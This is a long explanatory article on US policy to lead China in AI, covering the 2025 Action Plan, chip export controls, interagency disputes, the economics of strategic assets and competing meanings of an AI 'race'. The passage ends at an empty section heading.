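# The US policy of AI leadership over China through an "AI alliance"

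## The policy and the documents that state it

Since July 2025, the declared policy of the United States has been to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), with China as the main rival, and to offer other countries American technology to build on. The founding document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a 23-page strategy published on 23 July under the headline "Winning the Race". It sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and offers American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

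Both phrases are in the official text, but they carry very different weight. The dominance phrase is in an epigraph, a quotation from President Donald Trump on its own page before the table of contents. Trump first used it in Executive Order 14177 of 23 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). The sentence in the order covers artificial intelligence, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology, but the White House replaced the last two with an ellipsis in the Action Plan. Taken literally, the phrase commits the government to reaching and keeping a position that no rival contests. But neither document sets a measure, deadline or budget for that goal, and the order's practical effect was to create a council of up to 24 science advisers. Two months later, in a *Letter to Michael Kratsios* (2025), Trump used milder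 words. He asked how the country could be the "unrivaled world leader" in such technologies while "maintaining our advantage over potential adversaries", and an advantage is much easier to keep than an unchallenged position.

The alliance phrase appears in the plan's third part, on diplomacy, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is an archived copy of the full text. The White House recommends there that the Commerce Department collect proposals from groups of companies for complete packages of American AI. The State Department and the government's trade and lending agencies would then help to close the deals that meet American security requirements. The plan does not define "joining" the alliance, and it includes no treaty, membership list or admission procedure. A few paragraphs later, the White House asks the State Department to lead on a plan for "an AI global alliance" whose purpose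 is to bring allies' export rules into line with American ones. The text does not specify whether a country that buys the technology must also help to enforce the rules.

The plan is not law. When it appeared, CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, pointed out that it only makes proposals, and that these are limited to what federal agencies have the tools to do. Executive orders and regulations give the proposals legal force. Trump signed three orders the day the plan appeared, covering permits for data centers, AI exports, and ideological bias in the AI that the government buys.

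### Basic terms

AI chips are the high-performance processors that companies use to train and run AI models, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Compute is the processing power that those chips supply. A company can own the chips or rent time on them in someone else's data center, so a rule on chip sales does not determine who uses them. The layers of the AI stack, from the bottom up, are chips and data centers, models, software, applications and technical standards.

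A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities to identify such models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, rates the models, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The White House wants leading open models to be American because they could become global standards in business and research.

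An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence. Under a "presumption of denial", officials reject nearly all licence applications, while under "case-by-case review" they may approve them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, which Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains, BIS claims authority over items that foreign firms make abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if the items never enter the United States.

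On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever it would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". AI developers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order does not use the term in that sense. Its full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new name the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That would include spam filters. Trump left older regulations and contracts as they were and gave the science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress. Technology executives signed a separate "SI accord" that day, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super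 Intelligence'*.

Usage since then has been mixed. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its coalition on AI and chip supply chains, a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but writes "AI" four times later on the same page (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. In federal texts from after September 2026, "SI" means AI, which can badly mislead readers of export rules. For example, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of BIS's November 2026 chip rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, has a passage on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights" that describes a January 2025 control on the weights of ordinary advanced AI models.

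### The three pillars

The White House divided the Action Plan into three "pillars", and by CSET's count they contain 15, eight and seven sub-sections.

Pillar I, on innovation, is mostly domestic. The White House proposes to remove regulations that slow AI down, to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, and to speed adoption in business, government and the armed forces. China is a minor part of this pillar, though a Commerce Department center is to test Chinese frontier models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Pillar II covers infrastructure, meaning faster permits for data centers and chip factories, and above all electricity. It compares the two countries directly, saying that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

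Pillar III sets out the foreign policy, which is to export American AI to partners and keep advanced compute from adversaries. The White House proposes verifying where chips are located, monitoring more closely the countries through which smugglers might route them, and placing new controls on the components of chip-making machines. It also wants allies to adopt similar controls and not to "backfill", meaning sell what American firms may not. If allies do backfill, it names the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs as penalties. The rest of the pillar covers Chinese influence in standards bodies, the security risks of frontier models, and biosecurity.

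The plan does not mention immigration, according to CSET, which attributes the omission to disputes among Trump's supporters. The omission is odd for a strategy against China, because Google and many others who answered the government's call for comments stressed that immigration sustains the American advantage in AI talent.

### Who decides, and what each wants

Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who signed as national security adviser, a post he also holds. Kratsios's office wants foreign governments to buy American AI. "American AI is open for business," he told Asian digital ministers in August 2025, as quoted in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (Scott, 2025), which argues that the pitch leaves allies in a difficult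 position between Washington and technology of their own.

The State Department helps sell American AI abroad. Under the export order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the Secretary of State chairs the group of agencies that brings federal financing to the export packages. The department also launched Pax Silica in December 2025. It has wanted stricter limits on chips reaching China than the Commerce Department has.

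The Commerce Department has the most power over the policy. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, selects the export packages after consulting other departments, and its BIS issues the licences, so the same department promotes the sales and polices them. That arrangement came under strain in 2026 over Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly bought more than $4 billion of chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed broke export law by passing chips to Chinese users. The company denies wrongdoing.

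On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on a restricted list for months. "Commerce has the pen," he added, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Trump had approved action three times. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* reports that Lutnick feared a listing would raise trade tensions with China. Commerce denied one reported confrontation between the two secretaries. Apart from Bessent's own remarks, the case against Lutnick rests largely on anonymous officials, so his motives are less certain than the delay.

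The National Security Council, the president's staff for coordinating security policy, ended up on Treasury's side. When BIS issued a rule on 15 November to limit Chinese companies' rented use of advanced chips abroad, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the council. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign of the split, which seems right because agencies do not usually say that someone else wrote their rules. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026).

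Members of both parties in Congress now want Commerce to explain how it has used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute under which BIS works. Democrats told Lutnick to preserve records on Nvidia export decisions, and Republican committee chairmen asked Nvidia's chief executive and a senior Commerce official to appear, as the Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026). The November rule also raises a legal question. BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access to chips, apparently because it thought it lacked that power, and then issued the rule without the bill.

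Chip makers want buyers for their products. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a selection of friendly reactions, includes a statement from the chip designer Arm welcoming the plans to promote exports of the American stack. Nvidia has the most at stake, since its chips run the models of OpenAI and Anthropic and every change in licensing alters which countries and customers it can serve. The AI laboratories' interests only partly overlap with those of the chip makers. CSET traced several proposals in the plan, among them faster permits, limits on state regulation and better security for laboratories, to what prominent respondents had asked for. Since June 2026 the government has also wanted early access to the laboratories' frontier models under a voluntary framework.

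### From 2019 to November 2026

The aim of leading rivals in AI predates the Action Plan. Trump signed the first executive order on AI in 2019, citing the "paramount importance" of American leadership to the economy and national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). When BIS tightened its chip rules under President Joe Biden in October 2023, its main concern was again keeping the lead in AI, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The US also pressed allies throughout this period. Scott lists the first Trump administration's campaign against contracts with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm, and Biden's push for Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making machines.

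The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed over domestic AI rules. Biden's October 2023 order was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", and the text of the order that replaced it is in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) describes Biden's requirements as "onerous" and a threat to the American lead. The June 2026 order rules out any mandatory licensing of models. By November 2025 the language of the race had spread to research policy, and Trump's order in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) opens with a "race for global technology dominance".

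The Biden and Trump administrations also disagreed over who abroad may buy chips. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most favored one. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the rule but kept the older controls on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The US then loosened its controls on China itself. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and BIS wrote this into its rules a month later, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Trade diplomacy also affects when rules take effect. In November 2026 BIS again postponed its Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. The new date matches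 the end of the trade truce with China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

| Date | President | Step | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 | Trump | First executive order on AI leadership | White House |
| December 2020 | Trump | First guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI | White House |
| 7 October 2022 | Biden | Broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making tools for China | Mondaq |
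| 17 October 2023 | Biden | Tighter chip controls, covering more countries | Mondaq |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden | Executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Benton Institute |
| 2 December 2024 | Biden | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making tools | Mondaq |
| 13 January 2025 | Biden | AI Diffusion Rule | Mondaq |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump | Order replacing Biden's AI policy and commissioning the Action Plan | Benton Institute |
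| May 2025 | Trump | End of enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Mondaq |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump | Action Plan and three executive orders | CSET |
| November 2025 | Trump | Genesis Mission, on AI for science | Ballotpedia |
| December 2025 | Trump | Announcement of H200 sales to China | Mondaq |
| December 2025 | Trump | Order against a patchwork of state AI laws | White House |
| December 2025 | Trump | Launch of Pax Silica | State Department |
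| 13 January 2026 | Trump | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Mondaq |
| 14 January 2026 | Trump | 25% tariff on advanced AI chips not meant for the US supply chain | Mondaq |
| March 2026 | Trump | Proposed framework for federal AI legislation | White House |
| June 2026 | Trump | Order on AI security and voluntary early access to frontier models | White House |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump | Renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" | Hindustan Times |
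| 9 November 2026 | Trump | Affiliates Rule put off to 10 January 2027 | National Law Review |
| 15 November 2026 | Trump | Rule on remote access to chips; formal end of the Diffusion Rule | WilmerHale |
| 23 November 2026 | Trump | Megaspeed on the Entity List | RedState |

BIS's November 2026 rule brings Trump's chip export policy closer to Biden's. It formally rescinds Biden's worldwide licensing requirements, but it also requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight. The government was again treating buyers differently by country, sixteen months after its offer to "all countries willing".

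## Why officials treat AI as a strategic domain

American officials call AI "strategic", and the government treats chip buyers differently depending on their country. Officials use the word for technologies that affect national power too much, and in too many areas at once, for the state to leave them to private buyers and sellers. Valuable industries and essential weapons do not always qualify. Housing, for example, is a large part of any economy, but the people who build, buy and rent it already take account of most of its value. Similarly, an army can depend on machine guns and still buy them easily.

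### A test for strategic assets

Governments argued about "strategic goods" for decades without settling what the term covered. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a test, which the journal *Security Studies* published the following year. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe were then researchers at Oxford working on the politics of AI. They express the test as a product:

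Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that reaches people outside a transaction, so that the buyer and seller have little reason to allow for it. "Nationalization" has nothing to do with state ownership here; it means how far the externality favors one country over its rivals. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic at all. Ding and Dafoe attach no units to the factors, so the formula can show why an asset fails but cannot rank two close candidates. Most of their own examples fail:

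| Asset | Important? | Externality? | Does one country keep the benefit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M240 machine guns | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| A new brewing technology | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Publications in basic science | Yes | Yes | No |
| ITER, the 35-nation fusion project | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aircraft engines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics" by which externalities arise. In the cumulative logic, experience and scale keep newcomers out, and private investors avoid the long effort needed to catch up. China's aircraft engine makers still trailed the leaders when the paper came out, despite state support. In the infrastructure logic, an asset such as a railroad brings gains across the economy that its builder cannot charge for. In the dependency logic, a country risks losing access to foreign supplies it relies on. Britain's blockade in the First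 World War cut German explosives makers off from Chilean nitrates, which made up almost 80 percent of world production.

Advanced AI chips easily pass the test because all three logics apply. Few firms have the capital and experience that each generation of chips demands. Better chips raise productivity in computing, machine tools and robotics, and only a handful of factories can make the best ones. The United States relied almost entirely on foreign sources for cutting-edge chips, according to the 2021 *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired. One part of the case for chips is open to doubt, because Ding and Dafoe cite a study that found that chip firms capture most of the benefit of their own research, which would leave less for the state to correct.

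A high score does not determine what the state should do, because the logics can conflict. When Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, oil would make ships faster and extend their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil. Chip-making machines pose a similar problem. American firms held about half the world market when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Withholding the machines from China exploits its dependence on them but shifts sales to European and Japanese competitors.

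Frontier models are harder to score. If officials are right about their range of uses, the models are very important, and they raise productivity in firms that pay the developer only a fraction of the gain. They can also make the government dependent on a supplier, even an American one. In a June 2026 directive on military and intelligence AI, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and ordered agencies to make sure that no company could disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops rely on. Ding and Dafoe describe a precedent from 1988, when the clothing company Avtex alarmed the armed forces by announcing that it was closing. Avtex was the only maker of a rayon fiber that American missiles and rockets needed.

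Frontier models are weak on nationalization, meaning that it is hard for one country to keep their benefits to itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a rival can train a cheaper model on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. Many Chinese open models were already approaching parity with closed American ones in 2025, according to *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The faster abilities spread this way, the more models resemble basic science, which benefits everyone and gives no country an edge. Trump's directive also told agencies to help companies stop distillation, in effect an attempt to keep the benefits in the US.

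Consumer chatbots score lowest because their makers collect subscription income and users can switch to a competitor in minutes. But Ding and Dafoe count social networks as strategic because each user attracts others, and they saw a similar loop at Facebook and Amazon, where more users bring more data and better models. A chatbot that holds years of someone's files and habits might become similarly hard to leave. The score also depends on a government's goals. A government that cares about influence abroad would rate chatbots higher, especially where people in a country get most of their news through one foreign product.

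### The argument officials make

Officials' documents share the reasoning that AI increases economic and military power across many fields, and that an early advantage produces further advantages. They conclude that the state must steer the technology rather than wait for the market.

The commission called AI technologies "a source of enormous power for the companies and countries that harness them". The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published in December, places AI among the fields that "will decide the future of military power". It also lists the worldwide use of American AI and standards among the country's "core, vital national interests". The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden issued in October, states that AI "is likely to affect almost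 all domains with national security significance". Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026 but kept most of its reasoning, promising a "decisive and enduring AI advantage".

The claim that a lead in AI compounds has the least support. The commission listed among the things "we know" that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", but gave no evidence for this in its summary. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, whose companies sell computing services to the government. The claim may still be true, but the commissioners were hardly neutral about public spending on AI. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, makes the same assumption in its January 2026 strategy with the phrase "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026).

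Trump's science advisers have since given a more cautious reason to lead. In the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026), they conceded "significant uncertainty" about how and when some fast-moving technologies will affect national security. They want the country to lead in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not take it by surprise. An official in Biden's government made a similar case in 2024, warning of "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China", according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. This argument for leading as insurance holds even if early leads fade, and it also supports a more modest goal. The August strategy calls for "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, but only for a "competitive advantage" in military AI.

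US policy documents differ on how much the state should steer AI development. Biden's memorandum warned that the American edge "will be at risk absent concerted United States Government efforts". The commission wanted to double non-defense research funding for AI every year, to $32 billion by 2026. The August strategy sets a narrower rule, under which agencies should pay for research where companies have too little incentive and leave most later-stage development to the private sector. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, nevertheless saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in Trump's June directives, after a period in which the administration had given AI companies a fairly free hand.

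Ding and Dafoe warn against adopting subsidies or trade barriers just because something is labeled "strategic." In 1986 the US government treated the entire machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated five-year limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard models that no single country controlled, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Only a few specialized tools, such as grinders for ceramics, carried a real risk.

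### What armed forces want from AI

Armed forces want AI largely to shorten the time between detecting something and acting on it. Kitsch Liao, an outside analyst at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced a July 2026 strategy that is also meant to speed up decisions, as well as to maintain superiority at sea.

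The defensive version of the argument is the stronger one. The commission expected AI to guide drone swarms, cyberattacks and missile attacks faster than human operators could respond, so a country without its own AI would lose even if it only wanted to defend itself. But Liao fears that, at this speed, commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Bessent says Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in November 2026 that people must always take part in military decisions, which Liao supports.

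The Pentagon's strategy turns these aims into seven projects. One is to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.) Another is to turn technical intelligence about an enemy's equipment into weapons "in hours not years". Three others cover swarms, simulated combat and deterrence, and the last two are for administrative work.

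The most visible use so far is administrative. In December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, which gives its three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Such wide access does not show that AI wins battles. The department's orders suggest that it had trouble adopting what American companies had already built. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to waive internal rules. He also told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that systems do not reliably do what their users intend. In his directive five months later, Trump still described a gap between the models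 available to the public and those available to national security staff.

### Invention or adoption

If the difficulty lies in using AI rather than inventing it, an early lead may not compound. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding compares three industrial revolutions and finds that the rising power was the one that spread a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses in most industries, most widely through its economy. The usual explanation is that a country rises by dominating new industries early and reinvesting the profits. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but it was the United States that overtook Britain, which Ding credits to American manufacturers' broad use of machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan dominated much of consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more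 widely.

Electricity shows why adoption takes so long. The steam turbine, which Ding and Dafoe call crucial to the spread of electric power in manufacturing, arrived about a decade after the dynamo. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their plants with a separate motor for each machine. A British engineer, Charles Parsons, built the first modern steam turbine in 1884, but American factories electrified sooner than British ones.

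Ding and Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), finding that electricity's military effects were broad but slow to arrive. Their earlier paper describes how Germany started with more advanced radar than Britain, but the German navy did not share its work with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to intercept them. Britain quickly built its own radar into a working air defense system.

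There are good reasons to think that AI will spread faster than electricity did. The commission rejected the comparison, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) expected significant consequences "in the near future". Electricity needed new wiring, whereas new AI models reach users over existing networks. AI can also do some of the research itself. If models speed up the research that produces better models, one laboratory's lead could widen before the rest of the economy has adapted, and the officials' premise would be right. Ding and Dafoe predicted that AI would need decades to spread if it followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, but they wrote before ChatGPT, so their timetable is less reliable than their account of the obstacles.

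Those obstacles remain. In its Action Plan (archived by AGORA), the White House blames "limited and slow adoption" for holding AI back, especially in large organizations and in fields such as healthcare. It adds that AI's scientific predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments. The three industrial revolutions make it risky to assume that the country with the best model will gain the most from it, though they are a small sample and none involved a technology that could help improve itself. The R Street commentary concludes that Washington must spread American AI at home and abroad because controls on China will not be enough.

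Ding's theory also implies that educating many ordinary engineers to apply a technology does more to spread it than producing a few brilliant inventors. The August 2026 strategy includes apprenticeships and AI training for students in other sciences, but it also calls for "top-tier global talent". Eight months earlier, the National Security Strategy had warned against opening the labor market to foreigners in the name of "global talent".

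## What the word "race" claims

An early lead in AI matters most if the competition with China is a race, the word the White House used in the title of its Action Plan. But "race" can describe at least four situations, each depending on different facts.

A contest with a finish line needs a goal that both sides share, a clear sign that someone has reached it, and a prize that goes mostly to whoever gets there first. An open-ended rivalry needs only two countries that want an advantage in the same field, and the leader can fall behind and recover without anyone having won. In an arms race, each side builds because the other is building, so either might be willing to stop if it were sure the other would too. In a commercial innovation race, companies hurry because an early product brings customers, staff and investment.

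The meaning given to "race" affects policy. If the race has a finish line, speed and some recklessness can be justified, because little that happens afterwards changes the result. If the rivalry is open-ended, a country needs a pace it can keep up for decades. If it is an arms race, an agreement can leave both sides better off. A government that mistakes competition among its own companies for a contest with a foreign power may give those companies favors they do not need.

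### The Moon, the missile gap and AI

The Moon race had a finish line. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. The Soviet leadership approved its own landing program in 1964, but all four test launches of its N1 rocket failed, and American astronauts landed in July 1969. Everyone could see who had won, and within about five years both countries had stopped trying to send people there.

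The "missile gap" was mostly a mistake. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American analysts concluded that it was building such missiles much faster than the United States. The Air Force and the CIA expected it to have several hundred, almost certainly by 1961. That year a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, against about 40 American ones. The United States had been racing against a crash program that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not ordered, although he had boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The large Soviet buildup came only in the mid-1960s. American analysts have also underestimated Soviet progress. They once thought that the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after the United States.

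For AI, the usual candidate for a finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The argument that finishing first would bring a huge prize is that AGI would soon improve itself into superintelligence, in the technical sense, not the Trump administration's. Superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", according to *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

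Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that winning the race would bring a lasting advantage. In a letter excerpted in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Wang points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough. Wang would be wrong if the first superintelligence gave its owner overwhelming power within weeks, and nobody can rule that out from experience.

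American officials do not agree on the goal either. Several members of Biden's government wanted to reach AGI before China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu. Under Trump, David Sacks has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Competition for market share has no finish line, because a competitor can always win it back. In the Atlantic Council's response to the Action Plan (Brookie, Herr and colleagues), Trey Herr asked, "what are we racing toward?" He compared the plan with the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which industry encouraged a competition that no longer matched what either country needed for its security.

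The other meanings fit AI better. Both governments' documents plainly show the rivalry. The two countries also react to each other to some extent, most visibly over chips. American controls have led Beijing to put more effort into making its own chips and using scarce ones efficiently. The two armed forces watch each other as well. Janes, the defense publisher, reports that China's latest Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare. The Pentagon's strategy is to move faster than its rivals.

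The commercial race is the easiest to confirm. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) described industry research groups competing for a limited pool of talent. The Wire China reports that the leading companies are now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in pursuit of AGI, though it considers the story of a US–China race to AGI misleading.

| Meaning of "race" | What must be true | Moon race | Missile gap | AI |
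| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish line | Both sides share a goal, and coming first pays far more | Yes | No | Unproven |
| Open-ended rivalry | Both sides want an advantage in the same field | Yes, in space generally | Yes | Yes |
| Arms race | Each side builds because the other does | Partly | One-sided at first | Partly, clearest in chips |
| Commercial innovation race | Companies gain by being early | No | No | Yes |

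### What China is trying to do

Whether the United States and China are in a race depends heavily on whether they want to reach the same finish line. China's main AI policy is about adopting AI. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. It wants the use of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Research on better models is a supporting task, alongside data, computing power, open-source software and training. The policy sets no target for reaching any level of AI ability, let alone for reaching it before the United States, and as Transformer points out, it does not mention AGI.

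That changed slightly in March 2026. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides Chinese policy until 2030, is the first major national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The blog post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* translates the mention, which is only a few words long, as a need to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is less dramatic than the English one because it can also mean "general-purpose" AI.

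Readers of the Five-Year Plan formed opposite impressions. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls Beijing's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The economist Martin Chorzempa, in DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, against six in the 2021 plan, and found striking similarities to the American Action Plan. Both governments want to speed up AI development and adoption, and the Chinese leadership writes of winning "the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the leadership also promises "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and other technologies.

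These readings are compatible if we distinguish AI from AGI. The 52 mentions show that AI is central to Beijing's plans, but a single cautious clause is weak evidence of a sprint to AGI. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the transatlantic think tank GMF, also describes Beijing as prioritizing broad use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

Chinese laboratories are closer to the American picture. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to pursue AGI, but they have had much less money. Liu puts Zhipu's total from funding rounds and its stock market listing at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will get there, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing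 Award in computer science, argues that a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

A state-led push for AGI would probably require Beijing to gather its scarce chips in a few places, and Liu found no concerted move to do so. The Five-Year Plan includes a national computing network, which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum as a way to send work to idle data centers. The network spreads computing around rather than concentrating it as a crash program would. The plan also calls for exploring very large computing clusters, which could serve either approach.

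Researchers disagree about whether China is racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Two of them, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already denied that such a race was under way in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its mathematics on a current AGI race between the United States and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats the view that there was no real race yet, but cites signs of growing government interest, such as a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics and reported warnings to Chinese AI leaders not to travel to the United States.

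The skeptics have the better evidence, but there is less of it than the number of papers suggests. They often rely on the same work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and Liu has co-written with him. They also depend mostly on what Beijing publishes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive versions of rules, because its internal deliberations are closed. Public statements can also be false, as when Soviet officials denied for two decades that they had tried to land a man on the Moon. Chips, power plants and data centers would be harder to hide than a decision, so they are better to watch.

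### A race between two teams, in numbers

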